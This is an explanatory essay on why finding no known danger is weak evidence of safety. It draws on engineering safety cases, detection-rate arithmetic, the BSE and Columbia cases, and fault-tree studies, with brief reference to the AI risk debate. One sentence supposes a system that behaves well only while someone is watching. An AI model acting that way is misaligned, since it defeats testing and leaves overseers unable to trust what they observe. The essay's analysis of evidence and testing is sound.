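# Why finding no danger is weak evidence that a system is safe

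## What the objection claims and the terms it needs

People who defend a new technology often point out that nobody has shown how it could cause harm, and their critics reply that nobody has shown it is safe. This exchange comes up wherever somebody wants to use a drug, a bridge, a reactor, an AI system or anything else before there is much experience of it. Both positions sound reasonable, and each leaves the other side to supply the proof. The underlying question is how strongly a failure to find danger supports the belief that there is none.

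Both demands appear in the debate over advanced AI. The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that people who predict human extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only "two or three vague paragraphs" on how AI would kill everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which a machine makes paperclips out of human bodies. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has gathered more than 71,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories want the ban to last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". A person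 can ask for a mechanism and still want somebody to check for danger. Kaveh, for example, adds that the essay is not an argument against understanding AI better before developing it much further.

### Hazard, risk and "safe enough"

A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations for committees drafting safety rules, defines it a little more broadly, as any "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Hazard and Risk*, a page of advice from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of water on the floor of a room, which is a slipping hazard. If someone puts a barrier across the door, the water is as slippery as before, but hardly anyone can now fall on it, so the risk is small.

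The distinction between hazard and risk partly explains why people talk past each other. Someone who asks how a system could go wrong wants to know of a hazard and a path from it to harm, while someone who asks for proof that the system is safe is asking about risk. An engineer can name a hazard that carries almost no risk, like the puddle behind its barrier, and can also fail to name any hazard in a machine that will soon kill someone.

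Nobody can reduce risk to zero, and few people ask for it. According to Bassetlaw District Council's *Identify the risks and hazards*, the law requires British employers to protect people as far as is "reasonably practicable", not to eliminate all risk. Similarly, a cage would make a stepladder safer, but no one wants to buy a stepladder with a cage. ISO/IEC accordingly define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on the values of their society. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, adds that people usually tolerate more risk when the benefits are larger and when they think the risk is under control.

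"Safe enough" means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which is about the most capable general-purpose AI systems, uses the two phrases interchangeably. It also shows how a developer might define unacceptable risk numerically. In its illustrative example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Without such a definition, a reader would not know which harm "safe" refers to or how rare that harm must be.

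A second use of the word "safe" causes more trouble. ISO/IEC warn that the public takes it to mean protected from all hazards, and they correct this to protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". A lift might have an undiscovered brake flaw so bad that no tenant would ride in it if they knew. That lift is safe under the wording about recognized hazards but not under the definition in terms of tolerable risk. ISO/IEC's procedure does also tell people to identify each hazard, including reasonably foreseeable hazardous situations, so a lift does not count as safe just because an inspector declined to inspect it. The definition in terms of risk is better here because it makes safety a fact about the lift, whereas "no known danger" is partly a fact about what the tenants and the inspector know. The dispute is over how to infer safety from the absence of known danger.

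### Evidence, proof and the duty to supply them

Evidence for a claim is anything that makes the claim more probable. Proof is evidence strong enough to meet a standard. For example, if an engineer loads one sample from a batch of steel cable to twice its working load and it doesn't break, that is evidence that the batch is sound. If the buyer and the factory have agreed that twenty samples must hold at that load, the engineer has proved that the batch is sound only after all twenty have held.

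In engineering, "proved safe" means that someone has shown a thing to be safe enough, to a standard that the parties agreed on. It has never meant mathematical certainty. A mathematician would object to the word "proved", since the next metre of cable could still be bad. People on both sides of an argument about safety can abuse this ambiguity. A critic may demand certainty, which no bridge or kettle has ever had. A manufacturer may say that "nothing can be proved safe", using the mathematical sense to avoid having to show that its product is safe enough.

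The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it determines who loses when evidence is lacking. For example, a crane may have a worn hook that hasn't been inspected recently, so nobody knows whether it is sound. The crane stands idle if the owner has to show that the hook is sound, but it keeps lifting if the driver has to show that the hook is unsound.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. For the hook, the site manager might accept a glance from the ground or insist on a test with a heavy load. Courts also separate the burden from the standard: a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the party who brings a civil claim usually needs only to show that it is more likely true than not. The site manager could put the burden on the crane's owner but set the standard so low that a signature meets it.

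Some industries put the burden of proof on the developer through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Buhl and colleagues, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. This is a rule for what to do while evidence is missing, and it doesn't imply that most systems are dangerous, just as the presumption of innocence doesn't imply anything about how many defendants are guilty.

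Without such a rule, both sides easily slip into an argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. One side may argue that it is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, and the other that it is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe. A regulator who says "you may not open it yet" makes neither mistake.

### Four things "no known danger" can mean

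Consider a new design of footbridge, long and very light, meant to cross a river in a town. The designer tells the council that there is no known danger. That could be true in any of these situations:

- Nobody has looked. The designer has a drawing and a handsome model, and no engineer has examined either. The statement is true of this bridge, and it was true of every bridge on the day somebody first sketched it.
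- People have looked and found nothing. Engineers build a trial span, cover the deck with water tanks heavier than any crowd, measure the sag and check the welds. All is well. They have learned a good deal about the bridge under a still load and next to nothing about how it moves in a gale, or when several hundred people walk across it.
- An argument rules the known hazards out. The engineers list the ways in which a bridge of this type can fail and give a reason why each will not happen here. The deck's natural rate of swaying is far from the rhythm of footsteps; the foundations stand on rock, below the reach of floods. Such reasons can be excellent. They cover the hazards on the list.
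- Someone has estimated the risk, and it falls below a limit. The engineers put figures on wind, floods, crowds and corrosion, work out the chance of a collapse in any year, and compare it with a limit that the council had already chosen. The designer is now talking about the quantity that "safe enough" refers to. The estimate is still too low if the engineers forgot something and made no allowance for forgetting.

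The list is only roughly in order from the weakest situation to the strongest. Six months of well-aimed tests on the trial span may be better evidence that the bridge is safe than a collapse probability calculated from guesses. When there is too little data to calculate a likelihood, OPSS allows expert judgement instead, but expects the expert to give a rationale and estimate how uncertain the figure is. A council that receives the figure without the rationale and the uncertainty estimate is not much better off than it was with the water tanks.

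The designer can say "no known danger" in all four situations. Most councillors who hear this will assume that somebody has looked for danger, and probably that they looked hard. They may be misled even if the designer hasn't lied. The councillors can clear this up by asking who looked and what those people could have found.

The same question helps to sort the sceptics about AI. Someone who says only "I cannot think how it would happen" has searched their own imagination and found nothing. Kaveh argues that the physical world rules the scenarios out, because moving enough material around the globe takes a long time and an attack everywhere at once would require preparations that somebody would notice. This is a claim about known hazards, so a critic has to answer his reasons and cannot dismiss them by saying that people have failed to imagine things before.

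### The argument in four steps

With the terms in place, the safety engineer's objection comes to this:

1. A dangerous system can look harmless to the people who examine it.
2. How often this happens depends on how good the examination is.
3. So "we found nothing" supports safety only as far as the examination would have found something.
4. Where the possible harm is large, weak support is not enough.

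If this is right, the designer of a bridge whose collapse could kill a hundred people cannot show that the bridge is safe just by reporting that nobody found a danger. The designer must also show that the examination was good, or supply another kind of evidence.

Hardly anyone disputes that dangerous things can look harmless. A weld can have a crack inside it and a perfect coat of paint. The detection rate is the probability that a search would have found a danger if there was one. An inspector who walks the deck with a torch has a low detection rate for hidden cracks, and one who uses ultrasound has a much higher one. The rate depends on both the search and the danger. Ultrasound that finds nearly every crack has a detection rate of about zero for a deck that sways in the wind, however skilled the inspector is.

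Electricians follow the reasoning in step 3 when they check that a circuit is dead before touching it. They try their voltage tester on a source they know is live, then on the circuit, then on the live source again. A tester with a flat battery shows nothing on any wire, live or dead, so a reading of "no voltage" means little unless the tester responded to the live source both before and after. The routine also shows that it is possible to prove a negative, since electricians do so several times a day and trust their lives to the result.

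Unlike the other claims, the claim about large harms is partly a value judgement. A quick look is enough for a plank across a garden ditch but not for a bridge over a railway, even if it would detect faults at the same rate in both. People who accept all the objection's claims about evidence can still disagree about how large a harm has to be for the objection to apply, or how much support is enough. Refusing the bridge also has drawbacks, since the townspeople must go on walking two miles round or wading. The argument gives no figures for any of this. At most, it can establish that the council does not yet know whether the bridge is dangerous.

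### "No evidence" and "weak evidence"

Finding no danger is usually some evidence of safety. People often state the objection more strongly, with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but taken literally the slogan is false in most cases. If an inspector is more likely to report a problem with a bad bridge than with a good one, then a clean report is more likely for a good bridge than for a bad one. The report should therefore raise the council's confidence in the bridge, by an amount that a short probability calculation gives. Someone who believed the slogan would have to treat a design that engineers had tested for ten years exactly like one that no engineer had seen. The slogan is true only when nobody has looked for the danger, or when the search could not have found it.

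The defensible version of the objection is that finding no danger is often weak evidence that a system is safe. A pressure test on a gas pipe is one exception. The fitter seals a length of pipe, pumps air into it and watches the gauge. If the needle stays still, that is strong evidence that there is no leak, because any leak big enough to worry about would have moved it.

James Oberg, who had spent 22 years at NASA's Johnson Space Center as a mission control operator and orbital designer, described this error in an article for Today in July 2003. Investigators trying to find out what had destroyed the space shuttle Columbia had just fired a piece of insulating foam at a replica of a shuttle wing, and the foam had knocked a hole in it. Oberg wrote that the most dangerous safety delusion is that, as long as nothing points the other way, "it is permissible to assume that a critical system is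 safe", even if rigorous testing has not proved it so. Engineers who believe this, he wrote, take the lack of evidence of danger for "adequate proof of the presence of safety".

A person can deny that a clean record is "adequate proof" of safety and still count it as some evidence. NASA's managers relied on experience of earlier foam strikes and on a statistical analysis, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *One assumption too many?*. But nobody had tested foam against the panels on the wing's leading edge, and by Oberg's account, nobody who reviewed the engineers' study noticed that this danger hadn't been examined.

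## When failing to find a danger is evidence of safety

A manager who says "nobody has found a problem, so there isn't one" is making an argument from ignorance. The philosopher John Locke gave the argument its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in 1690, to describe a debating tactic in which one party demands that the other accept a proof or produce a better one. People rely on arguments of this form all the time, often correctly, although many logicians since Locke have treated the form as a mistake because ignorance seems to be a reason to suspend judgement rather than take a side. Probability theory shows fairly exactly when these arguments work.

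### Timetables and drug trials

In *Arguing from Ignorance* (2020), an academic study of reasoning about health, Louise Cummings describes someone planning a train journey from Belfast to Dublin. The timetable lists two stops on the way, Dundalk and Drogheda. A friend asks whether the train stops at Newry, and the traveller says no. This is an argument from ignorance, because the traveller concludes that the train doesn't stop there from having no evidence that it does. It is a good argument because the timetable would list Newry if the train stopped there.

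According to Cummings, the argument works only if the record contains everything relevant, which she calls the closed world assumption, and somebody has searched it as fully as they reasonably could. An old timetable, or one with a page missing, doesn't meet the first condition, and a traveller who reads the wrong column hasn't met the second.

Her other example is an imaginary drug for lowering cholesterol. The company tests it on 10,000 people in five countries, and a panel of independent experts reviews the results and finds no evidence of harm. Cummings holds that the panel can safely conclude that the drug does no harm. That is a little too strong, because the trial only shows that the drug has no common side effects that appear quickly. A trial of this size would almost certainly reveal a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred, but it would probably include no cases of one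 that affects one in fifty thousand. It would also miss any harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts.

Cummings also describes a real case in which officials spoke too soon. On 23 December 2011, England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, said there was no evidence that breast implants made by the French firm PIP were linked to cancer or more likely to rupture. The expert group examining the implants finished its work the following June and reported that they were around two to six times as likely as other implants to rupture or leak. Davies had based her statement partly on toxicity tests of the silicone filler, which can't show how easily the shell around it tears.

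### "No evidence" that beef was dangerous

British officials made the same kind of argument, with worse consequences, about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". This fatal brain disease emerged in British cattle in November 1986, and people wanted to know whether they could catch it by eating beef. In October 1987 an official circulated a list of prepared answers for press officers, which said there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans. Officials repeated this for years. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE probably had passed to humans, as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a related and fatal brain disease. By the time Cummings wrote *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, her earlier paper on the crisis, the variant had killed 105 people.

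The answer was true in 1987, but hardly anyone could have found such evidence by then. Scientists had studied which cattle fell ill and suspected feed that contained meat and bone meal. They had not tested whether people could catch the disease, because deliberately infecting anyone would have been unethical. They could only wait for human cases, and diseases of this family take years, sometimes decades, to produce symptoms. Somebody who caught BSE from a hamburger in 1986 would have seemed healthy in 1987. No human cases would have been visible yet whether or not beef was dangerous, so their absence was not evidence either way. Officials knew about this gap. A Mr Cruickshank at the agriculture ministry wrote to a senior colleague that "we do not know whether it can be passed to humans" and called this the most worrying aspect of the problem.

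The officials' best argument was that scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, had been present in British flocks for about 250 years without any sign that people caught it. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, considers the argument from ignorance sound in the case of scrapie. A team led by Paul Brown had reviewed the world's literature and completed a 15-year study of CJD in France, and in 1987 it reported no evidence that scrapie passed to humans. But this search could reveal a danger from BSE only if BSE behaved like scrapie, and by 1989 researchers knew that BSE could infect a wider range of animals than scrapie could.

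Scientists found a disease of this type in a domestic cat in 1990, and in 1992 they infected a marmoset with BSE by injecting it in the brain. The marmoset did not alarm the government's advisory committee, because other scientists had given marmosets scrapie in a similar way. The cases in cats were harder to dismiss, since cats had not been known to catch scrapie. Even so, in January 1994 the chief medical officer, Kenneth Calman, said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD. His statement relied on a weak search and also left out indirect evidence that pointed towards danger.

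Officials also failed to separate the claim that beef was safe to eat from the claim that BSE could not infect people. From November 1989 a ban kept certain cattle offal out of human food, so beef might have been acceptably safe even if BSE could infect people, as long as abattoirs obeyed the rules. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that some official statements did not explain that the reassurance depended on these precautions. The public took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all, and the inquiry considered this a significant reason why people felt betrayed in 1996.

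Cummings is kinder to the scientists, arguing that setting aside a question they could not yet answer let them work on others they could, such as how the disease spread among cattle. In *Protecting the Public's Health during Novel Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Cummings (2024) still counts the argument from ignorance among the mental shortcuts that helped people reason about BSE and COVID-19. This is a reasonable defence of how the scientists ordered their research, but it doesn't cover what officials told shoppers, who needed to know that the scientists had postponed the question rather than answered it.

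### How much a clean search is worth

The amount by which finding nothing should lower the estimated chance of danger depends on the search's detection rate, *d*. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 new machines, of which 200 are dangerous, so each machine has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the inspection. Suppose also that the inspectors never raise a false alarm, so all 800 safe machines pass.

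If *d* is 0.9, the inspectors catch 180 of the dangerous machines and miss 20. 820 machines pass, and 20 of these (2.4%) are dangerous. If *d* is 0.1, the inspectors catch only 20 and miss 180, so 980 machines pass and 180 of these (18.4%) are dangerous. The inspectors write "no danger found" on the certificate in both cases, but since 20% of the machines were dangerous to begin with, the certificate removes most of the doubt about a machine when *d* is 0.9 and very little when *d* is 0.1.

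The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. A 20% chance of danger is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. To update the odds, one multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the machine is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the machine is safe. A dangerous machine passes with probability 1 − *d* and a safe machine always passes, so the ratio is just 1 − *d*:

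odds of danger after finding nothing = odds of danger before × (1 − *d*)

With *d* at 0.9, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.025, which is again a probability of 2.4%. If the inspectors raise false alarms on a fraction *f* of safe machines, the ratio becomes (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*). A clean result is then weaker evidence of safety, and it is no evidence at all if the inspectors condemn safe machines as often as dangerous ones.

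The same formula gives the share of dangers that inspectors must catch to reach a target probability. They must catch 96% of dangers to lower the chance of danger from 20% to 1%, and 99.6% to lower it to 0.1%. A search that is good enough for a minor hazard can therefore be far too weak for a catastrophic one, where people want the remaining probability to be tiny.

The initial estimate of the chance that a machine is dangerous matters too. Suppose two people agree that a search catches 90% of dangers, and the search finds nothing. If one began at 1% and the other at 50%, they end at 0.1% and 9.1%. They can argue about the search without noticing that they disagree about how likely such machines are to be dangerous.

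Cummings's two conditions are factors in the detection rate *d*, which is the chance that the danger left a trace in the record multiplied by the chance that the searcher found the trace. In one of her examples, health officials test the blood of 10,000 restaurant workers in New York for hepatitis A, but the scientists read only the 2,500 results from the north of the city. If there is one carrier, and each worker is equally likely to be that carrier, the scientists have at best a 25% chance of finding them. With BSE in 1987, somebody could have read every medical record in Britain and still had a detection rate of about zero, because the records could not yet contain the cases.

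A third factor is whether people report what they find. If engineers would detect 90% of dangers but their managers would pass on only half of the bad news, the public would hear about 45% of dangers. Someone who initially put the chance of danger at 20% should then lower it only to about 12% if the company reports nothing.

### Reviewers who miss the same things

An obvious remedy for a weak search is to repeat it. Suppose five reviewers examine a machine, and each would catch half of all dangers. If they work independently, so that one reviewer missing a danger doesn't make another more likely to miss it, the probability that all five miss a given danger is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%. If the chance of danger was 20% before the review, it falls to 0.8% when all five find nothing. This is stronger evidence of safety than a single inspector finding nothing, even one who catches 90% of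 dangers.

Reviewers are rarely that independent. They may have trained in the same place, read the same documents from the manufacturer, and learned from the same past accidents. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being one that none of the five would recognise, and each reviewer still catches half of the rest. The chance that all five miss a danger is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 22.5%. If they find nothing, the chance of danger falls only to 5.3%.

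| Who searched and found nothing | Chance that they would miss a danger | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 20% |
| One inspector who catches 10% | 90% | 18.4% |
| One reviewer who catches half | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two independent reviewers | 25% | 5.9% |
| One inspector who catches 90% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Five independent reviewers | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Five reviewers who may share a blind spot | 22.5% | 5.3% |
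| Ten reviewers who may share a blind spot | 20.1% | 4.8% |

The five reviewers with a possible blind spot provide only slightly more evidence of safety than two independent ones. Doubling their number lowers the chance of danger by half a percentage point, and even a thousand of them would leave it at 4.8%, because they would all miss any danger in the blind spot. Adding one person of a different kind helps much more. If an outsider who would catch half of all dangers, including half of those in the blind spot, also finds nothing, the chance of danger drops from 5.3% to 2.7%.

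The 20% here is made up, and a real review team would struggle to estimate its own figure, since people can't list the things they would fail to recognise. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. Even if the chance of a shared blind spot were only 5%, adding more similar reviewers could never lower a 20% chance of danger below about 1.2%.

### Searching one's own imagination

The same rule applies when somebody says "I can't think of any way this could cause harm". Here the detection rate is the probability that this person would have thought of the danger if there was one. It may be high for a plank across a ditch. It is probably low for a new and complicated system, because the person has to know the relevant facts, combine them in the right order, and notice that the result is harmful. A danger that needs four ordinary events in a row is hard to think of unprompted,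 even if it is easy to understand once somebody describes it. In experiments, people leave out far more possibilities than they expect to.

The share of dangers that people find by imagining them is also unknown. An inspector can hide ten cracked welds among a hundred and count how many a colleague finds, but people rarely test their ability to imagine dangers this way. They stop when they run out of ideas, which happens whether they have thought of all the dangers or only the familiar ones. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, a psychology paper, connects this kind of reasoning to self-knowledge, because people who conclude that something is absent must assume that they would have found it if it were there. They are therefore relying on a belief about their own abilities as well as on what they found.

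The calculation still works when *d* is unknown. Suppose somebody thinks their search is equally likely to catch 90% of dangers or only 10%. On average it would miss half, so finding nothing lowers a 20% chance of danger to 11.1%. If they knew the search caught 90%, the chance would fall to 2.4%, and if they knew it caught only 10%, it would fall to 18.4%. The possibility that the search is poor therefore limits how much confidence they can draw from finding nothing.

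Polling more people doesn't help if they all understand the system the same way. A thousand people who have never heard of metal fatigue will agree that a smooth, polished aircraft wing looks sound. To be more likely to find a danger, they need information they don't already have, such as test results, records of similar systems, or advice from someone who has spent years testing wings until they break.

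### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" implies that failing to find a danger is never evidence of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues the opposite in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a post that people often cite in reply to the slogan. His argument depends on a definition that Allen Downey gives in *Absence of Evidence*: an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when the alternative is. The philosopher Elliott Sober has also analysed the slogan by comparing probabilities in this way. By this definition, finding no danger is evidence of safety whenever the search could have found one and raises no false alarms.

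If finding a danger would raise a person's estimate of the probability that a system is dangerous, finding nothing has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly. This is because the estimate before the search must equal the average of the possible estimates afterwards, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For example, the poor inspector who catches 10% of dangers has a 2% chance of finding one, which would raise the estimate from 20% to 100%, and a 98% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 18.4%. The weighted average of those two results is 20%.

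Yudkowsky opens with an example of someone who ignored this. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, argued at a congressional hearing that Japanese Americans were a threat. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", since it convinced him that they were saving the sabotage for later. But if Warren would have counted sabotage as evidence of a plot, he had to count its absence as some evidence against one. At most, he could have said that plotters biding their time would look the same as loyal citizens, which would make the absence of sabotage uninformative about that particular plot, not evidence for it.

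Critics of a new technology can make Warren's mistake by treating a clean test as a sign of hidden danger. Their argument is stronger if they say that the test could not distinguish a safe system from one that behaves well only while someone is watching. In that case the clean test provides little evidence of safety, but it still isn't evidence of danger.

The slogan is right in some cases. A net with a two-inch mesh will catch no one-inch fish even if the lake is full of them, so when *d* is zero, finding nothing is no evidence of absence. The same is true when nobody has searched, and the forum post *Zvi’s Law of No Evidence* points out that "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" could mean that nobody has looked.

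Even when a search could have succeeded, its failure may be little evidence that nothing is there. Yudkowsky, quoted in Econlib (2007), gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Animals rarely become fossils, so the lack of fossils from an intermediate species is only very weak evidence that the species never lived. Applying the slogan here would be wrong in principle, but the error would make almost no practical difference.

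Most of what remains is a confusion between evidence and proof. The statistician John Cook (2011) notes that the slogan would be correct if it were about proof. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is excellent evidence that dodos are extinct, but it is still logically possible that one is hiding somewhere. Some members of the public make the same distinction without any training. When Cummings surveyed 879 people in Britain about this kind of reasoning, one 62-year-old man considered a food additive that people had used for 40 years and scientists had tested many times. "That suggests safety," he wrote, "but doesn't constitute proof of it."

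So the two sides disagree less than it seems. The Bayesians are right that a search that finds no danger should make people more confident that a system is safe. People who use the slogan are usually worried about how much more confident it should make them, which matters more for a safety decision.

### Arguments from ignorance in real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. These covered a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace, European air traffic management as a whole, and a store for radioactive waste in Switzerland. Two reviewers read each case separately (only the main diagrams of the argument in the two aviation cases), marked whatever seemed fallacious, and then agreed on a joint list. They did not try to establish whether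 the systems themselves were safe.

The reviewers found fallacies in all three cases. In the plan for closer flying, for instance, four statements were supposed to show that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three were just claims that somebody had specified various parts of the training. Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five existing catalogues of fallacies to list 33 that are likely to appear in safety arguments.

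The list of fallacies includes arguing from ignorance, except when the argument cites "a sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence that has turned up none". The example given of the fallacy is a safety case that says all credible hazards have been identified and that no evidence exists of any others. The argument is fallacious because it mentions no effort to look for others. The same statement could be part of a sound argument if the developer also described a thorough search.

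This states the calculation's rule in words, with "sufficiently" in place of a number. A developer can supply the number by stating how likely danger seemed before the search, how low that probability must fall, and why the search was good enough to lower it that far. Without this information, honest reviewers can accept the rule and still disagree about whether a search was exhaustive enough.

The study also shows how much two careful readers can differ. In the case for closer flying, one reviewer flagged 15 fallacies and the other 18, and the joint list had 29, so they had four in common. Each reviewer caught roughly a quarter of what the other had found. Part of the gap arose because one reviewer noticed that the argument kept repeating a faulty inference and stopped marking it after the first few times. But all four shared fallacies were of that type. Among the other types, one reviewer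 flagged ten fallacies and the other three, with no overlap.

Comparing lists like this is an easy way to estimate a detection rate. If a second reviewer finds few of the flaws the first one found, both have probably missed many. The estimate tends to be too high when the reviewers share a blind spot, because flaws that neither can recognise appear on neither list.

Both reviewers found the Swiss case the most convincing of the three. Its developers argued that a formation called Opalinus Clay was stable enough to hold radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years. One reviewer flagged an argument from ignorance in it, but both later agreed that the reasoning was not fallacious. Greenwell and colleagues do not identify the passage or explain the change of mind. The episode at least shows that the reviewers did not treat every argument from ignorance as an error, and that a trained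 reader can mistake a sound one for a fallacy.

Greenwell and colleagues did find evidence missing from the Swiss case. For instance, its developers claimed to treat uncertainties conservatively but gave no evidence that they did. A panel of experts had also chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, and the document did not record which suggestions the panel had rejected or why. Greenwell and colleagues recommended listing some of these scenarios with the reasons for rejecting them, so that readers could more easily check whether the panel had dismissed something important.

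## Why people fail to imagine hazards

People rarely know how well they can imagine hazards. In 1978, three psychologists came close to measuring this for an ordinary machine, and found that people barely notice when a list of the main causes of a failure leaves out half of them.

### The car that won't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) tested how people read a fault tree, a diagram with a failure at the top and a branch below it for each kind of cause. College students looked at a tree for a car that fails to start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two groups saw trees missing three of the six named branches. All the students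 read in their instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

In a study reported by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), students used a diagram of possible causes, called a fault tree, to estimate why a car fails to start. Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without those three branches. If they had noticed the missing causes, they should have attributed 46.8% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%.

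| Who answered | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

One group of 29 students saw a tree with some causes of failure removed. They moved only about 16% of those causes' share of failures into "all other problems" and spread the rest over the causes they could still see. Another group of 26 students moved only 28%, even though their tree left out the battery, which students with the full tree blamed more than anything else.

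The mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and students with the same tree moved 16%, so Slovic and colleagues are a little unfair to call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The groups were small, so neither figure is precise. Still, the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, overlooked more than half of what was missing from a diagram of a machine they repaired for a living.

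In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower overall estimates of how often cars fail to start. A short list of hazards can therefore make a system look safer. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when the tree split it into two branches, so whoever draws up the list influences the estimates even if every entry is correct.

All these causes were familiar. Anyone in the study could probably have explained what a flat battery does, but they gave it too little weight when nothing reminded them of it. With a new kind of system, people may also lack the relevant knowledge, so a reminder might not help.

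### Why unlisted causes seem unlikely

If the students trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the main causes, they could reasonably estimate that little was missing. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation, called credibility, against two others. The availability explanation is that causes people don't see are slow to come to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. For example, a student might count a corroded battery cable under "battery" when the researchers would count it under "starting system".

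Russo and Kolzow gave subjects cover stories that made the fault tree more or less credible. They also observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted causes into categories. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although the subjects had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like. Availability was a broad source of error, and unclear categories added to it. Vague labels may explain some of the underestimate in 1978, but better labels would not have eliminated it.

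When people judge risks of any kind, they treat an event as likely if they can easily remember or picture an example, an effect called availability. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found in 1962 that people who managed property on flood plains seemed to assume they could lose no more than they had in recent floods.

The same habit makes people exaggerate dangers that are easy to picture. Students and members of the League of Women Voters judged that murder killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. After biologists publicly raised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Whether people can picture a disaster is therefore poor evidence of whether a system is dangerous.

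Experts also tend to be too sure of their estimates. In 1976 two researchers asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

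### How engineers search for hazards

Engineers have known for decades that they cannot rely on inspiration to find hazards, so they have developed methods that make a team consider every part of a system in turn. The best known in the chemical industry is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. The team works through a detailed drawing of the plant section by section. For each section, it combines a property, such as flow, pressure or level, with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation from what the designer intended, and the team looks for its possible causes and consequences.

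Suppose a pump fills a petrol tank, and a controller stops the pump when a float gauge shows that the tank is 90% full. The team has reached the tank and combines "more" with "level". It might write down:

| Possible cause of "more level" | Consequence | Existing protection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The float sticks at half full, so the pump keeps running | Petrol overflows and its vapour catches fire | High-level alarm | Check whether the alarm uses the same float |
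| Petrol drains in from a taller tank through an open valve | The tank overflows with the pump switched off | High-level alarm | Fit a valve that lets petrol flow only one way |

The team then moves on to "less level", "more pressure" and so on. The guide word prompted the team to consider overfilling, but they had to think of the stuck float and the taller tank themselves.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components instead. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail and traces the effects forward. The float could stick high, stick low, or leak and sink, and each failure would affect the pump differently. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers treat FMEA as a supplement to HAZOP that adds information on how equipment fails.

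An analysis that examines components one at a time can easily miss failures that affect several at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Slovic and colleagues include missing such failures among six ways experts overlook routes to disaster. Others are ignoring operators' mistakes and failing to understand how a system works as a whole.

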